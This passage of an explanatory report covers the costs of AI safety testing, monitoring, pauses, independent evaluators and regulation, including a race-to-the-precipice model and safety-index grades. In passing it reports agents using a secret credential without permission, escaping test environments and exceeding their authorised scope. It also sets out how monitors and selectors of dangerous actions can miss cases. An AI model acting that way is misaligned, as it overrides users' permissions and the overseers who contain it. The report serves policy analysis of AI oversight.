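| Grades 1 and 2, GPT-6 Astra | 13.62% | 136,200 | 34,050 | $1.9 billion |

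About 20 people working eight-hour days could review Astra's serious flags. Reviewing the minor ones as well would take more than 4,000 additional people, so a developer has to leave those to software or check only a sample. Better alignment can also offset part of its cost, since the difference between Astra and Sol saves nearly $10 million a year in review.

These rates are rough because customers' tasks differ from those of OpenAI's engineers, and because a complete task has more steps that could raise a flag than the one step the simulation repeated. Many flags may also be false alarms. If only 10 of the 627 daily flags were real problems, finding each one would take reviewers about 16 hours and cost about $2,350.

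Responding quickly adds a cost that doesn't depend on the number of flags. When OpenAI's system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Keeping one person from each team on duty at all hours would cost $3.9 million a year at $150 an hour. On-call staff would cost less, but a false alarm at night could still stop an expensive training run.

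If use grows tenfold and the monitor flags the same share of tasks, the company needs ten times as many reviewers. The cost per task falls only if the model misbehaves less, the monitor raises fewer false alarms, or software takes over more of the review.

### Heavy oversight for a few actions

The two-stage classifier saves money by reserving expensive checks for suspicious exchanges. A more ambitious version of the idea would reserve very expensive oversight for the small share of actions that could cause a catastrophe. If f is the share of actions that get the special treatment and m is how many times more they cost than ordinary ones, the added cost is

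**f × (m − 1)**

If 0.1% of actions cost 100 times as much, the total cost rises by about 10%. Treating every action this way would make the system cost 100 times as much. A developer could afford to use several independent monitors, use a slower model that it has examined much more thoroughly, or have a human decide for the few actions that matter.

The difficulty is identifying the dangerous actions. Suppose a selector finds all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The special treatment then covers 1.1% of all actions, and the added cost rises from 10% to 109%. A stricter selector would be cheaper but would miss some dangerous actions, which would then get only ordinary oversight. As dangerous actions become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the added cost.

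The type of task doesn't reliably show how much monitoring is needed either. In one of the cases that raised a serious flag in OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, which looks like routine debugging. Astra used a secret credential to read messages without asking for permission. A selector based only on the request would probably have assigned the task to cheaper monitoring.

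Developers can avoid part of this problem by controlling access instead of trying to recognise danger. A company protects its bank account by giving a few people access and making everyone else submit a request, not by studying every employee's behaviour to decide who might empty it. In the same way, a developer could let only heavily supervised agents change a production system, handle a frontier model's weights or approve a training run. The dangerous actions would then all pass through a few known points, which the developer can count in advance to estimate the cost.

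This works well when the danger comes from a permission that the developer can withhold. It works less well for dangerous knowledge, because an ordinary answer to a customer with no special access can cause harm. It also offers little protection against poor work spread over thousands of small research tasks, none of which would qualify for expensive oversight on its own.

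## Who pays, and do careful developers carry most of the cost?

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the cost of running agents. A developer with $1 billion to spend on both can therefore put about $833 million into running agents, while a rival that does no monitoring can put in the full $1 billion. Any delay for testing puts the careful developer further behind.

When testing and monitoring are voluntary, their cost falls on the developers that choose them, while everyone shares the benefit of fewer disasters. A careful developer could catch up after a one-time cost, but a recurring cost sets it back with every model. Careful developers may then either fall behind or cut their precautions to keep up.

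### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

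Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it can expect to gain εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

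**s = μ / (e × n)**

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A higher μ increases it, because capability then matters more and a team gains less by taking risks.

The table shows the probability of a disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas. At that value, dropping all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability.

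| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when the teams know least. This is a problem for supporters of published capability evaluations, because each developer can use them to learn how close its rivals are. However, the model leaves out the main purpose of such evaluations, which is to find and fix dangers.

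In the model, when each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), where e is the enmity between teams, so stronger teams take more precautions. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, for example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2.

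The model assumes that safety work sets a team back only by slowing it down. That fits a delayed release or computation diverted to monitoring, but it is a poor description of an $800,000 bill for benchmarks, which hardly slows a large developer down. The model also assumes a single race with one prize, whereas the lead on Epoch AI's index has changed hands about every seven weeks. It has no customers who prefer a safer product, and no regulator.

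### How much developers differ

Developers don't publish comparable accounts of their safety spending, so any comparison has to rely on what they promise, what they disclose and how their models behave.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

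A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, so even the leader could do much more by copying practices already in use. The gap between the combined best practices and the median company was widest for governance, at 75% versus 20%. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

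These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The documents also leave companies a lot of freedom. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues think could let standards weaken across the whole industry. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without appearing to add any risk.

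All twelve developers had published a framework, so the study couldn't cover those without one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, three of them Chinese: Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Seven researchers and governance experts graded the companies using public information and what the companies told them. These are the July 2026 grades in the three areas closest to testing.

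| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | D |
| Z.ai | F | D− | D |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

The ranking can change quickly. Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

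Some of the low grades may reflect a lack of disclosure more than a lack of testing. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* notes, and Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model works in practice. A developer could be running good tests without publishing the results, although those tests wouldn't help outsiders judge its models.

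Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that tests of the models themselves also found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. In the same week, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index combines four public evaluations with a new one that checks whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. When an outside company runs such tests, even a developer that does no testing gets some evidence about its models at someone else's expense.

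Open-weight developers also avoid most of the per-use cost. Once customers run a model on their own machines, the developer can't monitor it or screen the requests. Customers who want safeguards must pay for them themselves, and those with bad intentions will run the model without any.

The comparisons support the claim that a few developers do much more than the rest, though even Anthropic gets only a C+ overall. The comparisons can't show how much more those developers spend.

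### Pledges to pause, and actual pauses

Pausing development is the most expensive precaution a developer can promise. Anthropic used to pledge that it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

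This is close to the leader's strategy in the race model, where safety depends on the size of the lead. A reasonable defence is that if a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But a condition like this will rarely be met if leads last only weeks. And if every developer adopts it, none will pause in a close race, which is when danger is greatest in the model.

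The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, Axios reports.

Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in August in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and in September it went 11 days without training or evaluating its most capable models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

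Such pauses are expensive because they leave computation idle. OpenAI's planned spending on computation for 2026 averages about $137 million a day. If the two weeks in August and the 11 days in September each left 10% of that computation idle (an invented share), they cost OpenAI about $340 million, or about 100 times the $3.4 million estimate for testing one model before release.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra is dated 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the planned release. That delay could cover most of the short time a model stays in the lead.

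These weren't obviously the costs of being careful. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents escaped from their test environments, so part of the $340 million resulted from earlier mistakes. The shelved release is a better example of a cost of being careful, because OpenAI found the problem in testing, before customers had the model. A developer that hadn't run those tests would have released the model on time and earned the revenue.

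### Costs that large developers can absorb

The competitive argument is weaker for fixed costs than for costs that grow with use. Suppose, for illustration, that a full testing programme, including staff and studies with human participants, costs $80 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, so the programme would take about 0.1% of its revenue. A developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 16% of it on the same programme. If the careful developers are also the largest, they can afford the tests far more easily than the rivals that skip them.

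The burden of monitoring doesn't shrink in this way. A 20% overhead takes the same share of a small developer's computation as of a large one's. The competitive argument is therefore strongest for monitoring and delay, and weakest for the tests that most discussions of safety costs are about.

The difference in size also gives large developers a commercial reason to want everyone tested. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals. According to a Mozilla report cited in the article, open-weight models were just over four months behind leading closed American models in capability. A law requiring every developer to run the hypothetical $80 million programme would barely affect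 Anthropic but might drive a small open-weight developer out of the market.

Developers can also recover part of the cost through a reputation for safety. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. If they succeed, careful developers will get some of their money back through sales and influence. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

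### Whether carelessness costs more later

A developer that skips tests may pay for it in repairs, lost customers, lawsuits and official inquiries. A purely self-interested developer would test if

**Δp × L > C**

where C is the cost of testing, L is what an incident would cost the developer and Δp is how much testing reduces the probability of one. Take the $3.4 million estimate and add $15 million for computation wasted during a two-week delay, so that C is $18.4 million. If an incident would cost the developer $1 billion, testing pays for itself when it reduces the probability by at least 1.84 percentage points.

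A developer counts only its own losses. If the same incident cost society $50 billion, testing would be worthwhile for the public even if it lowered the probability of the incident by only 0.037 percentage points. When the reduction falls between that figure and the developer's own break-even point, the developer saves money by skipping tests that the public would want it to run. Liability for damage would close part of this gap, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company is worth.

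Events in 2026 give limited support to the idea that careless developers face consequences later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to contain its agents, pause its work and extend its monitoring. On 30 September, according to METR's *Updates* page, METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about the incident. Reuters reported the same day that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.

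But the two companies named in these inquiries have the best grades in the index. They run the most demanding tests, so they had more opportunities for a test to go wrong, and they disclosed what happened. A developer that neither tests nor reports may have had similar incidents without anyone finding out.

In April Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a few trusted organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. By 12 June the US government had barred Anthropic from releasing it to foreigners, and didn't lift the ban until 30 June, according to NDTV. A developer that tests for dangerous abilities and announces the results can attract restrictions that a less open rival avoids, at least for a while. But a rival that releases an equally dangerous model without warning would probably face a much harsher response later.

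### Paying for rivals' safety

Careful developers also pay for tools that others use for free. Anthropic paid to create Petri and Bloom, and OpenAI published much of its test suite for monitoring written reasoning. In the first section's example, the pioneer spends $40 million a year on research that benefits every developer that uses the results.

This adds to the pioneer's burden, but it also makes care cheaper for everyone else, so a rival gains less by being careless. A rival that would have needed $100 million to match the pioneer's care can now do so for $60 million. Whether it does so depends on the recurring costs, because even with free software it must still pay for the test runs, the experts and the delay.

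The first developer to build a testing tool can recover some of the cost by publishing it, because outside users find faults in the tool and improve it. If the tool becomes a standard, the developer also benefits from having a model that already does well on it, though this is a reason for others to be cautious about a developer's own benchmarks.

### Who funds the outside evaluators

METR relies on donations, so philanthropists pay for much of its evidence about commercial products. Those donations have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, a research organisation, of which about $17 million would go to METR. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, and that in August 2026 it announced commitments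 of around $71 million, raised in six months.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors often spread a commitment over several years. If we assume METR receives the $71 million over three years, it will get about $24 million a year from this source, less than twice what it received in 2024. Hiring is also a constraint. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff and that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it has struggled to hire enough researchers.

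Other evaluators have other sources of money. The British government funds AISI, so taxpayers bear the cost. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for staff who work inside Anthropic, testing its safeguards and assessing its models. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

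When developers pay evaluators directly, the developer that asks for an evaluation bears the cost, but the evaluator has a reason to please its customer. NPR reports that another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, which gives the firm a further reason to please Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor that writes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether clients will stop hiring it.

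An evaluator that refuses payment can still have ties to the companies whose models it tests. METR has disclosed that free access gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, that it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with company employees. An evaluator with no financial stake in a developer can also have weak bargaining power. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, although 20 are often necessary under the evaluators' own standard.

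The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published an open letter asking developers to use evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) replies that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has made existential risk one of its main causes, and that people move between these organisations, their funders and the AI companies. This is a fair reason to want a wider range of funders, but it is a different problem from evaluators being paid by the company they are testing. A donor who worries about AI risk might prefer alarming findings, whereas a developer with a model to sell would usually prefer reassuring ones.

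Pooled funding would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For companies with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The paper's precedent is the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. The first of these began as an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865.

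Such a fund would spread the cost much more evenly, because a developer that did no testing of its own would contribute at the same rate as the most careful one. A $10 million contribution would pay for about three rounds of testing at $3.4 million each. Charging a percentage would also avoid the disadvantage that fixed costs create for smaller companies. But joining would be voluntary, so a developer that now saves money by skipping tests could save it by staying out of the fund, unless customers, insurers or a government insisted on membership.

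### How law shifts the cost

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not change who bears the cost. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) and NVIDIA agreed to monitor their systems' capabilities and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory can save money by doing less than it promised without breaking the law. The accord covers companies with poor grades, such as xAI, but no Chinese or European developer signed it.

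California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The rule may also favour vague promises, because a company that says it "may consider" testing is much less likely to violate its framework than one that commits to a specific test. A $1 million fine alone also won't persuade a company to keep a promise if doing so means a delay that wastes $15 million of computation.

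New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 has a threshold of $500 million in revenue. Thresholds like this protect small companies from fixed costs they could hardly bear, but they can also make costs jump suddenly for a company that crosses the line. If that company had to run the hypothetical $80 million programme, its safety spending would rise from nothing to 16% of revenue. A revenue threshold could also miss a developer that gives away a powerful model and earns little from it.

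The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including foreign developers that offer them in the EU. Those that sign the Code of Practice must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Act's duties put some of the recurring cost on every developer they cover, careful or not. But according to NPR, the Act only recommends outside evaluators for large developers, and no law required outside evaluation as of the end of September.

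Lawmakers are trying to create a market for independent verification. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that governments license independent organisations to check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills. One creates a framework for such organisations, and the other creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic had backed both in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day he signed. Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps, and a bill in the US House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would do the same nationally. CNBC reports that OpenAI supports that part of the bill.

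Licensing verifiers doesn't determine who pays them. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, warns that without government oversight, evaluators could depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. If each developer chose and paid its own verifier, careless developers would have an incentive to look for the cheapest and most lenient one. The government could prevent this by withdrawing licences from lenient verifiers, by assigning a verifier to each company, or by paying all verifiers from a compulsory version of the fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose.
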